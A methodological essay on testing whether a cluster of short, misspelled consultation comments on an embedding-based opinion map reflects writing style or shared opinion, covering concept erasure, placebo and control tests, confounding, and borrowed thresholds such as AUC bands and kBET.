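Matching requires people outside the cluster who write like those inside it. The invented map has 75 such people for D's 70 flagged members, which is just enough. If every short, misspelled comment were in D, there would be nobody outside D to match with its flagged members, and clustering within bands would not help either. The closer the style model's AUC is to 1, the less anyone can learn from either method.

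### Erasing style from the embeddings

*Concept erasure* changes embeddings so that a model, usually a linear one, can no longer predict a chosen property from them. It keeps all 600 residents on the map and can handle several features at once. The main studies of document clustering use least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*.

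Let $X$ be a comment's embedding and $Z$ its style features. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the table of covariances between each entry of the embedding and each feature, and $\Sigma_{XX}$ the table of covariances among the entries themselves. A linear change turns an embedding $x$ into $Px+b$. Since adding a constant has no effect on covariance,

$$\text{Cov}(PX+b,\,Z)=P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$$

For this to be zero, the matrix $P$ has to send every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. Each column is the direction in which embeddings tend to move as the corresponding feature increases. Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix, which maps every embedding to the same point. LEACE uses the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average of $\lVert PX+b-X\rVert^2$.

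To find it, Belrose and colleagues first multiply the embeddings by a matrix $W$ that stretches and squeezes them until they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. Each entry of the original embedding is then a weighted sum of uncorrelated parts. The parts that covary with style have to go, and removing anything else would only make the change larger. Reversing the stretch with $W^+$ gives

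$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding and $\Pi$ keeps only the directions that covary with the features, namely those spanned by the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. Two rounds of ordinary regression give the same result. The first predicts the style features from the embeddings. The second regresses every entry of the embedding on those predictions and subtracts the part they explain.

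*LEACE* uses an example with four points to show that the obvious way to remove a feature can change the embeddings more than necessary. To adapt it to the invented town, suppose the first entry of an embedding is a resident's position (1 for, −1 against) and the second is position plus terseness (1 terse, −1 fluent). The four kinds of resident then lie at (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). Setting the second entry to zero removes terseness, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second entry with a copy of the first, which also removes terseness but has an average squared change of only 1, because it keeps the second entry's information about position.

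LEACE would also break up the mixed cluster in the earlier example of fluent and terse supporters and opponents. Erasing terseness cuts the squared distance between fluent and terse people on the same side from 0.19 to about 0.03. That is less than the 0.09 between terse people on opposite sides, so clustering would first merge people who agree. The terse comments would still lie closer to the middle than the fluent ones, because erasure can't add opinions that people didn't write down.

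### Numeric features and short comments

LEACE's guarantee is stronger for categories than for numeric features. For categories, such as flagged and unflagged, zero covariance means that both groups have the same average embedding, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess under any of the usual measures of loss. Belrose and colleagues show that $Z$ can also contain numeric columns, such as log length or the spelling error rate, but the guarantee is then only that a linear least-squares prediction of the feature will do no better than guessing its average.

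They also give a simpler formula for collections in which every item's features are known, as they are on a finished map:

$$x'=x-\Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(z-\bar z)$$

This method regresses the embeddings on the measured features and keeps the residuals. It changes the embeddings even less than LEACE does, but that is a disadvantage on short comments. If the reliability of the error rate is 0.17, as in the earlier calculation for six-word comments, the regression removes only about 17 per cent of the shift caused by a resident's true spelling habits. LEACE removes everything along the direction it finds, so it does not depend on how accurately the analyst measured each person.

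This advantage disappears when the embeddings have more dimensions than there are comments. A regression with 3,072 predictors can reproduce the error rates of 600 residents exactly, including any measurement error, and LEACE then gives the same result as the simpler formula. First reducing the embeddings to about 50 dimensions with PCA avoids most of the problem, since 50 predictors would explain only about 8 per cent of a feature's variance by chance.

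The analyst should erase style from the larger embeddings, before compression, and then repeat the tool's own compression and clustering. Erasing two features from a two-dimensional map instead, such as the one that Kouchou AI clusters, would normally leave every comment at the same point.

### What erasure has done to real collections

The idea of removing a known influence before grouping texts predates these methods. Thompson and Mimno (2018) studied topic models, which find sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They observed that when a collection combines several sources, the most prominent patterns often just reflect which source each text came from. Their remedy works on vocabulary, so it does not apply to embeddings.

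*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) uses LEACE to solve the same problem in embeddings. The researchers took summaries of US congressional bills, executive orders and newspaper articles, all sorted by people into 21 policy topics. They embedded the texts with ten models and ran k-means with 21 clusters before and after using LEACE to erase the source from the embeddings. For bills and newspaper articles embedded with MiniLM, a small general-purpose model, erasing the source raised purity from 0.346 to 0.507 and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and topics from 0.148 to 0.268.

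Purity rose in all 40 combinations of model and sources, but the gain was close to zero in some. For executive orders and newspaper articles, it rose from 0.289 to 0.290 with the multilingual model E5-small and from 0.273 to 0.283 with the larger E5-large. Fan and colleagues suggest that the source signal may be less distinct for this pair of sources.

A separate test supports this explanation. The researchers measured how often the nearest text to a court summary or news article was its counterpart from another source or in another language. Erasure helped most in collections where a single direction explained much of the variance (correlation 0.79), presumably because that direction encoded the source or the language. An analyst could run the same check before erasing anything. If length correlates strongly with the first principal component of the town's comments, erasing length may rearrange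 the map. A feature spread across directions that each explain little variance has little influence on k-means.

Fan and colleagues model an embedding as a sum of contributions from content, the known nuisance, unknown nuisances and noise. Erasure removes only the known nuisance. On the invented map, erasing length and spelling would leave slang, punctuation and politeness in place, so D could survive because of unmeasured habits. The model also assumes that content and nuisance are unrelated. If they are related, erasure can remove some of the real opinion too.

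Kiepura, Ash and colleagues repeated the experiment under stricter conditions in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026), learning each erasure from one part of a collection and testing it on the rest. They also compared erasure by source label with methods that estimate the nuisance from the embeddings alone. The table shows their results for the three kinds of policy text with E5-small. The AUC is for a linear classifier trained to predict the source.

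| What they removed | AUC for source | Purity by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 | 0.242 |
| The leading principal direction | 0.892 | 0.318 |
| 32 directions found by a neural network | 0.713 | 0.263 |
| The source, using its label | 0.658 | 0.352 |

Erasing the source by its label gave the best result on both measures. But removing the 32 directions erased far more information about the source than removing the leading principal direction, and it produced worse clusters. It probably removed topic information too. Showing that style has become harder to predict is therefore not enough to show that the new clusters reflect people's opinions any better.

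Both studies erased source or language, not writing style. A bill summary and a newspaper article differ in style, but also in purpose, length and the aspects of a policy they cover. Kiepura and colleagues state that they did not examine whether their findings extend to style. Style is also harder to measure than source, which has an exact label, because a spelling error rate from an eight-word comment is mostly noise. These results are good evidence that linear erasure can improve clusters, but weak evidence about how much it would change a map of short comments.

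### How complete is the erasure?

An AUC of 0.658 for the source is well above guessing, even though LEACE is supposed to remove all linear information. That guarantee is exact only for the data used to calculate the erasure, and Kiepura and colleagues tested other documents. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of image embeddings, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a linear classifier fitted and scored on the same data as the erasure has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that result doesn't show whether the erasure works on new data.

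The analyst in the invented town could calculate the erasure on 300 residents, apply it to the other 300, and test whether style still predicts anything in the second group. If it does, the erasure was partly fitted to chance patterns in the first group, and some real style differences probably remain on the full map too.

Nonlinear models can often recover an erased property when linear ones can't. Kiepura and colleagues also erased the language from summaries of Swiss court rulings in German, French and Italian. A linear classifier identified the language with an AUC of only 0.577, but a small neural network reached 0.923. In one experiment in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), LEACE reduced accuracy at predicting the erased property only from 88.0 to 84.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

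The Swiss embeddings improved despite the leftover information. Before erasure, a ruling's counterpart in another language was among its ten nearest texts 49 per cent of the time, and afterwards 97 per cent. Distances between texts can evidently become much more useful even if a neural network can still identify each text's language.

LEACE can miss some effects of comment length when length is entered as a single number. Liu and Shu found that very short and very long Reddit comments each occupied their own region of the embedding space. If short and long comments both lie to one side along some direction and medium ones lie to the other, that direction can have zero covariance with length. LEACE would not remove it, and k-means could still use it to separate the short comments from the rest. Entering length as five bands solves this, because LEACE then gives all five bands the same average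 embedding, but it also removes up to four directions instead of one.

### Is any change enough to break the cluster?

D may break up after erasure only because it was already unstable. k-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres, and different starting centres can produce different clusters. The analyst should first repeat the clustering on the unchanged embeddings, perhaps 100 times, and record what share of the pairs in D stay together. If restarting alone lowers that share to 80 per cent, a fall to 80 per cent after erasure is no evidence that D reflects style.

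The second control is to erase something irrelevant. Belrose and colleagues used it when they removed part-of-speech information from language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the increase came from losing the part-of-speech information rather than from removing directions in general.

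Such controls do not always give such clear results. In another test on the Swiss rulings, Kiepura and colleagues had a neural network pick 32 directions, gave them to LEACE, then repeated this with 32 random directions. The counterpart of a ruling was among the ten nearest texts 91 per cent of the time with the chosen directions and 92 per cent with the random ones. LEACE removes whatever covaries with the numbers it receives, and random directions covary most with the strongest patterns in the embeddings, which in this collection include language. Without the control, the improvement would have seemed to show that the network had picked the right directions.

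Equal size should mean an equal amount of change, not just an equal number of directions. One direction that carries length may account for a tenth of the variance on a map, while a random direction among 3,072 accounts for about 0.03 per cent on average. Kiepura and colleagues measure the size of an erasure as the share of the total variance that it displaces:

$$\nu=\frac{\sum_i\lVert x_i-r(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2}$$

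To match 32 chosen directions on this measure, they needed between 40 and 43 random ones.

In the invented town, the analyst could calculate $\nu$ for the erasure of length and spelling, then erase random directions until the same share of variance is gone, and repeat this with new directions perhaps 200 times. If D keeps 37 per cent of its pairs after style is erased but a median of 78 per cent after the random erasures, style matters to D in particular. If that median is instead 42 per cent, D was never a stable group, and the pairs it loses when style is erased are no evidence about style.

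### Can style alone bring the cluster back?

Unlike the methods so far, which remove style, a placebo test keeps only the style. Following Liu and Shu, an analyst could randomly shuffle comments among the town's flagged residents, and separately among the unflagged ones.

On a single map, however, the analyst learns almost nothing from this test. Shuffling only reassigns the 600 embeddings to different people, so a rerun from the same start will return the same four clusters. The number of D's members who land in D again follows from the counts alone. It is 70 × 70/145 + 30 × 30/455, or about 36 of the 100, compared with 17 if the analyst ignores style and shuffles everyone. The difference only confirms that the flag predicts membership, which the analyst already knew.

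The replacement comments therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the old consultations that most councils have on file. The analyst could replace each resident's comment with one about, say, library opening hours that has about the same length and error rate, so that nothing about cars is left. The analyst would then embed the new comments with the same model and sort them into four clusters, repeating this for perhaps fifty random draws. If D's members still end up together far more often on average than expected by chance, their writing style is enough to form a group. A negative result is less conclusive, because opinions about libraries will also separate the comments.

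Editing the comments themselves is more direct. The analyst can correct the spelling in D, embed the corrected comments and count how many now lie closer to the centre of another cluster. It is harder to lengthen D's comments without changing their content, but the analyst can instead cut 100 fluent comments from A, B and C to the lengths found in D. Suppose correcting the spelling moves 4 of D's 100 comments out of the cluster, while cutting moves 60 of the 100 fluent comments into it. Then D's comments cluster because they are short and leave out the reasons a longer comment would give, and the misspellings that drew attention to the cluster have almost no effect.

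## What if people who write alike also think alike?

If cluster D breaks up when the analyst holds style constant, its members may still share an opinion, because schooling, age, region and first language can affect both how residents write and what they think. In the town with the outer estates, for instance, many of the residents who misspell words also have no bus. If flagged residents oppose the closure more often, erasing style removes that difference from the map along with the spelling.

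In a causal diagram, an arrow means that one thing influences another:

$$\text{style}\leftarrow\text{background}\rightarrow\text{opinion}$$

Background is a *confounder* here, a shared cause that makes style and opinion go together although neither influences the other.

### How much background shows in style and content

*Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 239,000 essays by 60,000 applicants to the University of California. It described the content of each applicant's essays with 70 topics and the style with 89 features, such as counts of commas, long words and pronouns. The topics explained 16 per cent of the variation in household income, the style features 13 per cent, and scores on the SAT, a standardised admission test, 12 per cent.

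Topics and style together explained only 17 per cent, so they mostly carry the same information about income. Topics alone explain about 16 per cent, but they add only about 4 percentage points once you know an applicant's style. Holding style constant would therefore remove about three quarters of the information the topics give about income, even though the topics are what the applicants chose to write about.

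Some of this overlap comes from the measurements. The software's "style" features include counts of words about family and health, which are content. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, warn that a long list of style controls can absorb content, while a short list leaves some style behind. They avoided such controls by having an LLM rewrite essays by US school students in several styles while keeping the arguments. Students from better-off families scored 0.67 points higher on a six-point scale. Content accounted for 69 per cent of that gap, style for 26 per cent and differences in scoring standards for the rest. The estimate assumes that content and style add separately to a score, and statistical models, not teachers, scored the rewrites.

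Political opinion also shows in writing about other subjects. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o guess whether US internet users were Republicans or Democrats from texts on non-political topics. Its F1 score was 0.69 on the site Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit, where random guessing would give 0.5. These scores combine many texts by each user. With a single text, which on Reddit meant all of a user's comments in one forum, the score was only 0.61, so a single consultation comment on a non-political subject would presumably reveal even less. The study does not separate style from content either, and one of the revealing words, "Tesla", is a topic.

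Alvero and colleagues also show how to hold a shared cause constant when it has been measured. The topics explained 49 per cent of the variation in SAT scores, but perhaps only because richer applicants score higher and write about different things. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis within each tenth of the income distribution. The topics still explained 40 per cent of the variation among middle-income applicants and 25 to 30 per cent among the richest, so income is not the whole explanation.

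If a consultation form asks for a postcode, the analyst can run the same check by neighbourhood. But people on the estates may object because they have no buses. That objection is real even if the analyst knows its cause, yet a comparison between neighbours who all lack a bus would show no difference.

### Comparing the votes of people who write alike

To find out whether the people in D share a distinct opinion, the analyst needs an *independent opinion measure*, evidence of a participant's view that does not come from the clustered text. Suppose the town's form also asked residents to tick "for" or "against". The table shows two invented versions of their answers, with the same comments and the same flags for short, misspelled ones in both.

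| Residents against the closure | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside D, both versions | 45 of 75 (60%) | 170 of 425 (40%) | 215 of 500 (43%) |
| In D, version one | 42 of 70 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |
| In D, version two | 56 of 70 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The two versions differ only in the votes. Style predicts membership of D equally well in both, and erasing style would change the map in the same way.

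In version one, D's members are more opposed to the closure than everyone else (54 per cent compared with 43 per cent) only because D contains more flagged people. Its members vote exactly like outsiders with the same flag status. In version two, D's members are more opposed than outsiders who write like them, by 20 percentage points among the flagged and 40 among the unflagged.

The raw gap can be split into these two parts. Let $w_b$ be the share of D's members in style band $b$ and $p_b$ the share of those members who are against the closure, and let $v_b$ and $q_b$ be the same quantities for outsiders. Then

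$$\sum_b w_bp_b-\sum_b v_bq_b=\sum_b w_b\,(p_b-q_b)+\sum_b (w_b-v_b)\,q_b$$

The first sum on the right compares people who write alike. The second is the part of the gap that arises because D has a different mix of writers. It is 0.55 × 0.60 − 0.55 × 0.40, or 11 points, in both versions. The first sum is 0 in version one and 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 points in version two, which makes up the full gap of 37. (Kunievsky and Pertusi divide the gap in essay scores by the same kind of arithmetic.)

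These figures are imprecise because D has only 100 members. The 95 per cent interval for the first sum runs from about −12 to 12 points in version one and from 15 to 37 in version two. In version one, D could still differ from similar writers by ten points, so the analyst should report the interval instead of "no difference".

Even if D reflects writing style in version one, its members' views still count. Across the whole map, 87 of the 145 flagged residents (60 per cent) oppose the closure, compared with 182 of the 455 others (40 per cent). If the council deleted D as an artefact, it would discard almost half of the group more likely to oppose the closure. It should count each member of D under the position they ticked and report the 20-point difference between flagged and unflagged residents.

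### What counts as independent

An opinion measure can overlap with the style measure unnoticed. In *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context*, Atienza-Barthelemy, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.46 between support for Catalan independence and use of Catalan rather than Spanish among Twitter users in 2017. They inferred each user's opinion from the accounts the user retweeted, but their language score also counted retweets, so anyone who retweeted a pro-independence politician's message in Catalan moved up on both scales. Some of the correlation may therefore come from this overlap.

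Votes on a platform like Polis avoid this problem, but participants don't vote on every statement. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis consultations and found that participants had access to fewer than half of the statements. A missing vote may just mean that the participant never saw the statement, so the analyst should choose a statement that nearly everyone saw, probably one the organisers wrote at the start.

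The votes themselves are also better to use than the groups Polis forms from them. Polis can report only two to five groups, and Gelauff found that its exported groups cannot be reproduced from the votes, partly because each round of clustering starts from the results of the previous one.

### Spelling that signals a side

Sometimes opinion influences style directly, because people choose a slogan or an in-group spelling to show which side they are on:

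$$\text{opinion}\rightarrow\text{style}\rightarrow\text{membership of D}$$

If opinion affects the map only through writing style, holding style constant hides the differences in opinion. This is *over-adjustment*, which means controlling for a result of what one wants to study. Suppose opponents of the closure start to write "klosure" as a joke, and many of their comments form a cluster. Everyone who uses the spelling opposes the closure, whether inside the cluster or outside it. An analyst who compared only the comments with that spelling would find no difference in opinion between the cluster and the rest, and if they stopped there, they would dismiss a group with a unanimous opinion.

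A shared cause also produces no gap within the band if opinion doesn't otherwise affect where people appear on the map, as in version one. The analyst therefore can't use the gap to decide which diagram is right, but the level of opposition offers a clue. It is 100 per cent among people who write "klosure" and 60 per cent among the flagged residents in version one, so short, misspelled comments are at best weak evidence of which side someone is on.

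Regional language can signal a person's opinions. In *Aye or naw, whit dae ye hink?*, Shoemark, Sur and colleagues (2017) studied tweets from the year before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum. To keep topic out of the comparison, they looked only at choices between forms with the same meaning, such as "fae" and "from". Users of pro-independence hashtags chose the Scottish form 1.44 per cent of the time, and users of anti-independence hashtags chose it 0.73 per cent of the time. The researchers left out words for "yes" and "no" because both sides had Scots slogans, including the hashtags #VoteAye and #JustSayNaw. A dialect spelling can therefore signal support for either side, and an average dialect score would not show which.

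Stewart, Pinter and Eisenstein found a larger difference in Catalonia in *Sí o no, ¿què penses?* (2018). Supporters of independence wrote 28 per cent of their tweets in Catalan, and opponents wrote 6 per cent. But the researchers could not exclude people living elsewhere in Spain, where few people write Catalan, because too few tweets carried a location. Part of the difference could therefore arise because where people live affects both their language and their opinion on independence. *Political Homophily in Independence Movements* (2017) reports a link in the same direction in Catalonia, the Basque Country and Scotland.

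Language is not a reliable substitute for opinion, even when the two are strongly linked. Atienza-Barthelemy and colleagues found a third, moderate group whose opinions were closer to those of the pro-independence side but who wrote almost entirely in Spanish, like opponents of independence. A map based on language would have grouped these users with people they disagreed with.

Some political spellings also look like mistakes. German writers who want to include women and non-binary people may write "Lehrer\*innen" (teachers) instead of the masculine "Lehrer". *What affects people’s use of and attitudes toward gender-inclusive language?* (2025), a review of 34 studies, concludes that liberal people use inclusive forms more often. A spelling checker may count these forms as errors, and the analyst may then erase a political choice, mistaking it for carelessness.

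An analyst can check whether a writing style is a habit or a signal of opinion by comparing what the same person writes on different subjects. Shoemark and colleagues found that people used slightly fewer Scottish forms in tweets about the referendum than in their other tweets, which suggests that most of them were not using Scots to campaign. Stewart and colleagues found the opposite in Catalonia, where people's use of Catalan was 3.3 percentage points higher in referendum tweets. However, neither difference was statistically significant when the researchers compared referendum tweets only with other tweets that had hashtags. Tweets with hashtags reach a wider audience, so people may have been adapting to their readers rather than to the topic.

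If the town's form had an unrelated question, the analyst could look at the residents' answers to it. Someone who misspells words there too probably does so out of habit.

### Who writes in

A map includes only people who took part, and both style and opinion can affect that decision:

$$\text{style}\rightarrow\text{taking part}\leftarrow\text{opinion}$$

This can create a link between style and opinion even if the town as a whole has none. Suppose the town has 6,000 adults, of whom 1,450 would write a comment that earns the flag and 4,550 would not, and 40 per cent of each group oppose the closure. Among the 4,550, 10 per cent take part whatever their view, which gives 182 opponents and 273 supporters. The other 1,450 find writing harder, so whether they take part depends more on how strongly they feel. Of their 580 opponents, 15 per cent take part (87 people), compared with about 7 per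 cent of their 870 supporters (58 people).

These totals match version one, where 60 per cent of flagged and 40 per cent of unflagged residents oppose the closure. Comparing participation rates would not reveal the problem, because one in ten people in each group takes part.

After adjusting for style, the comparison between D's members and outsiders who write like them is still valid, provided that nothing except style and opinion affects who takes part. But the adjustment cannot recover the views of people who stayed silent, so the council would be wrong to conclude that 60 per cent of the town's less fluent writers oppose the closure.

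Even the comparison within bands can fail if a third factor influences both whether people comment and what they write. Suppose angry residents comment whatever their view, while calm residents comment only if they oppose the closure. All the calm comments would then come from opponents, so a cluster of them would look like an opinion group even if calm and angry residents across the town were equally likely to oppose the closure.

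Detecting this requires information from outside the consultation. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) compared the party affiliations that 218 active members of the Reddit forum r/politics reported in a survey with the political leaning of the articles people posted there. If the town already has a residents' survey with a question on the closure, the analyst could compare its results with the consultation's in the same way.

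### The same vote for different reasons

A yes-or-no question misses much of what people say in their comments. In version one, 42 flagged members of D and 45 flagged outsiders are against the closure. If 30 of the 42 object because they have no bus, and only 9 of the 45 do, then D has a distinct concern that the vote could not reveal. Supporters of the closure may share this concern if they want the buses to come first.

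In version two, D clearly has an opinion that its style does not explain, but it may not be a separate group. If 160 of the 215 opponents outside D are in cluster B, then 89 per cent of B is against the closure, and on the vote alone D could be part of B, differing only in its poor spelling. The analyst should compare D with each of the other clusters as well as with all outsiders combined, and should compare the reasons people give.

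### Coding reasons when there are no votes

Many consultations ask only an open question, and the best substitute for a vote is then to have readers who do not know the clusters code the comments, as in the matching test. One person corrects only the spelling, capitals and punctuation, and shuffles the comments. Two others separately record each writer's position and reasons from a fixed list that includes "unclear". The analyst then compares the codes for members of D with those for outsiders in the same style band, as with the votes.

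An LLM could make the corrections faster, but it needs strict instructions to change only the spelling, because the French rewrites often added claims. Deliberate misspellings like "klosure" should stay, since correcting them would remove a sign of the writer's position.

The readers will make mistakes. If they identify a position correctly with probability $a$, whichever side the writer is on, a true difference $\Delta$ between two groups appears on average as

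$$(2a-1)\,\Delta$$

Blind coding can make a real opinion group look stylistic, because readers sometimes misjudge a writer's opinion. Lee and colleagues had five people judge Reddit users' politics from samples of their comments. On average, one reader was right 85 per cent of the time, and the majority of the five was right 92 per cent of the time. At those rates, the 20-point gap among flagged residents in version two would shrink to 14 points with one reader and 17 with the majority. A six-word comment gives readers far less evidence than a sample of a user's comments. If they are right only 70 per cent of the time, the gap shrinks to 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 145 comments.

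Correcting the spelling doesn't remove all the effects of style either. Kunievsky and Pertusi note that readers may think an idea is weaker or less developed than it is because the writer expressed it badly. A six-word comment is still short after correction, and readers may mark it "unclear" or assume that its writer had no reason. The analyst should report the share of unclear comments in each group. If readers can find a reason in only 15 of D's 70 flagged comments, they have learned very little about the other 55.

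The codes also come from the text that the tool clustered. "About time, trafic is a joke" supports the closure, but a hurried reader could take "joke" for opposition, and an embedding model could place the comment near the opponents for the same reason. The code and the cluster would then agree because both were wrong. An LLM reader might share more mistakes with the embedding model than a human reader would. If even 50 residents answered a closed question on the form, the analyst can check the readers' codes against those answers and estimate $a$ for this consultation.

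## When is the evidence strong enough to call a cluster stylistic?

The checks on cluster D give an AUC of 0.775 for predicting membership from style, and show that D keeps only 37 per cent of its pairs after style is erased. A verdict also requires thresholds, and no published study appears to have validated one for either number. The closest work compares embedding models with each other. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French*, for instance, used k-means to sort three collections of texts into three groups and reports purities of 0.67 and 0.65 for two models, but gives no purity above which style would be a problem. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) compared four ways of representing the style of students' posts and chose the one that best separated pairs by the same student from pairs by different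 students, but the best of the four may still not be good enough.

An analyst could borrow a threshold from another field, and several look suitable at first.

### AUC bands

On an opinion map, a high AUC is a reason to suspect that a cluster reflects writing style, but its meaning depends on how well style predicts other groups on the same map. D's 0.775 is unusual if compact groups of neighbours typically reach 0.66, but not if they typically reach 0.80. The best-known labels for the AUC don't take this comparison into account. The statisticians Hosmer and Lemeshow call values from 0.70 to 0.80 "acceptable", from 0.80 to 0.90 "excellent" and from 0.90 "outstanding", according to *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)*, a study of hospital deaths after heart attacks. D's AUC would be "acceptable" on this scale, but the scale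 is for models that are meant to predict well, such as one that predicts which patients will die.

The AUC also depends on who is in the data, which is why *Stage-dependent predictors of atrial fibrillation recurrence after catheter ablation* does not compare AUCs between groups of heart patients. If a consultation form allows only 20 words, comments will differ little in length, and length will probably predict cluster membership less well than on a form with no limit, even with the same embedding model.

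White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) state in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* that the bands have no scientific basis, even in medicine. They collected 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers and found too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below, which suggests that some researchers reanalyse their data until they reach the next band. An analyst could easily do the same by trying nine, ten and twelve words as the limit for a "short" comment. The hospital study proposes a different scale, based on its authors' experience, on which an AUC above 0.72 indicates "very large" differences between hospitals. The AUC for D's style is therefore acceptable according to the bands but indicates a "very large" difference on the hospital study's scale.

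### Standardised differences of 0.1

Researchers who match treated patients with untreated ones check the result with the *standardised difference*, the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread:

$$d=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}}$$

Here $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the averages of the two groups, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ their standard deviations. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, used the standardised difference to compare heart attack patients in Ontario who left hospital with a prescription for statins with those who left without one. Before matching, the largest difference was 0.91, for a history of high blood fats. Among the 2,430 matched pairs, no characteristic differed by more than 0.03. Some researchers treat 0.1 as the limit, but Austin notes that there is no consensus,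 and *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* cites 0.25 as an alternative.

The 0.1 limit can do its original job on an opinion map, which is to check whether D's members and their matched partners really write alike. It will be hard to meet. If two independent groups of $n$ people come from populations with the same average, 95 per cent of observed differences lie within

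$$\pm1.96\sqrt{2/n}$$

For 2,430 people per group this is 0.06, but for 70 it is 0.33. (Matched pairs aren't independent, so Austin proposes a resampling method for them.) A significance test is no substitute. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics*, which examined 894 medical articles, points out that a difference can lose significance after matching simply because the sample shrank. If a difference of 0.2 in comment length remains between D and the partners, the analyst should match more closely or adjust for it.

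The limit of 0.1 can't show whether D has a distinctive style, because almost any compact group on the map would exceed it. If a feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a standardised difference of 0.1 corresponds to an AUC of only 0.53. The limit doesn't work for opinions either. The standardised difference between 60 and 55 per cent opposition is 0.10, so the analyst would have to rule out a gap of five percentage points, but the interval for D extends 12 points in each direction.

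### Silhouette bands

Rousseeuw, who introduced the silhouette in 1987, observed that methods like k-means always return the requested number of groups, "whatever the data are like". The silhouette helps an analyst judge whether those groups are artificial. Analysts usually credit a later book by Kaufman and Rousseeuw for the bands used to interpret it. *Classifying development stages of primeval European beech forests* reports that most of its own clusters averaged below 0.25, which indicates "no substantial structure". The encyclopedia entry *Silhouette (clustering)* calls averages above 0.5 "reasonable" and above 0.7 "strong".

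Useful clusters of comments can score far lower. In *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* (2021), the final clusters had a silhouette of about 0.11, but human annotators thought better of them than you would expect from that score. This may be partly because the highest possible average silhouette differs between datasets. *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (2025) shows how to calculate an upper limit for a given dataset, which an analyst could report next to the score.

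Even a perfect set of bands would not help with D, because the silhouette measures separation and not its cause.

A silhouette computed on three or more style labels, instead of on clusters, can make the styles look better mixed than they are. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, studied a similar use in biology, where a score near 0 is supposed to show that cells from different laboratories are well mixed. The silhouette compares each group only with its nearest neighbouring group, so a group that overlaps one other can score near 0 while remaining far from all the rest. On one collection of breast cells, the worst attempt at mixing got the best score. This problem doesn't arise with only two style labels, such as flagged and unflagged, but an analyst who divides comments into five length bands would face it.

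### Batch-effect tests

Biologists who measure gene activity in single cells often process them in batches, and small differences in handling can make cells cluster by batch instead of by type. This is the nearest equivalent in biology to a stylistic cluster. Büttner, Miao and colleagues (2018) developed a test for it called kBET, which takes a cell's $k$ nearest neighbours and checks whether the batches have the same shares there as in the whole dataset:

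$$\kappa=\sum_i\frac{(n_i-kf_i)^2}{kf_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of neighbours from batch $i$, and $f_i$ is that batch's share of all cells. The test repeats this for many random neighbourhoods and reports how often the mix of batches differs significantly from those shares.

On the invented map, flagged and unflagged comments could serve as the two batches. The flag applies to 24 per cent of all comments, so a neighbourhood of 25 should contain about six flagged comments. If it contains twelve, $\kappa$ is nearly 8, well above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level with two batches.

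However, kBET assumes that batches are interchangeable and would mix perfectly without technical errors, whereas residents who write differently are not interchangeable. If people on the outer estates misspell more words and also have no bus, flagged comments would gather in one part of the map even if the embedding model ignored spelling. As a partial remedy for such differences, *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* runs kBET separately within each cell type. The analyst in the town could run it separately among supporters and among opponents. If flagged supporters still lie apart from unflagged supporters, the map separates people who voted the same way, but this may be because they gave different reasons.

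kBET has no natural threshold to borrow either, since its result depends on the size of the neighbourhoods. The history of one threshold in use shows how such numbers arise. Büttner and colleagues applied kBET to blood cells from eight people and found that 75 to 90 per cent of neighbourhoods passed when they tested each cell type separately. *Systems spatiotemporal dynamics of traumatic brain injury at single-cell resolution* later counted its own batches as well mixed if more than 75 per cent passed, and gave those blood results as the reason. The figure described how much eight blood donors differed. It was never a tested limit, and there is no reason for it to hold for comments about traffic.

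### Planting groups on the map

An analyst can calibrate the checks for an opinion map by adding artificial style groups of known strength, which is more useful than relying on any threshold. Büttner and colleagues evaluated kBET, a test for batch effects, in the same way. They simulated 500 cells in two batches and shifted the average activity of 1, 10 or 20 per cent of the genes in one batch. Because they knew the size of each batch effect, they could see how strongly the test responded to it.

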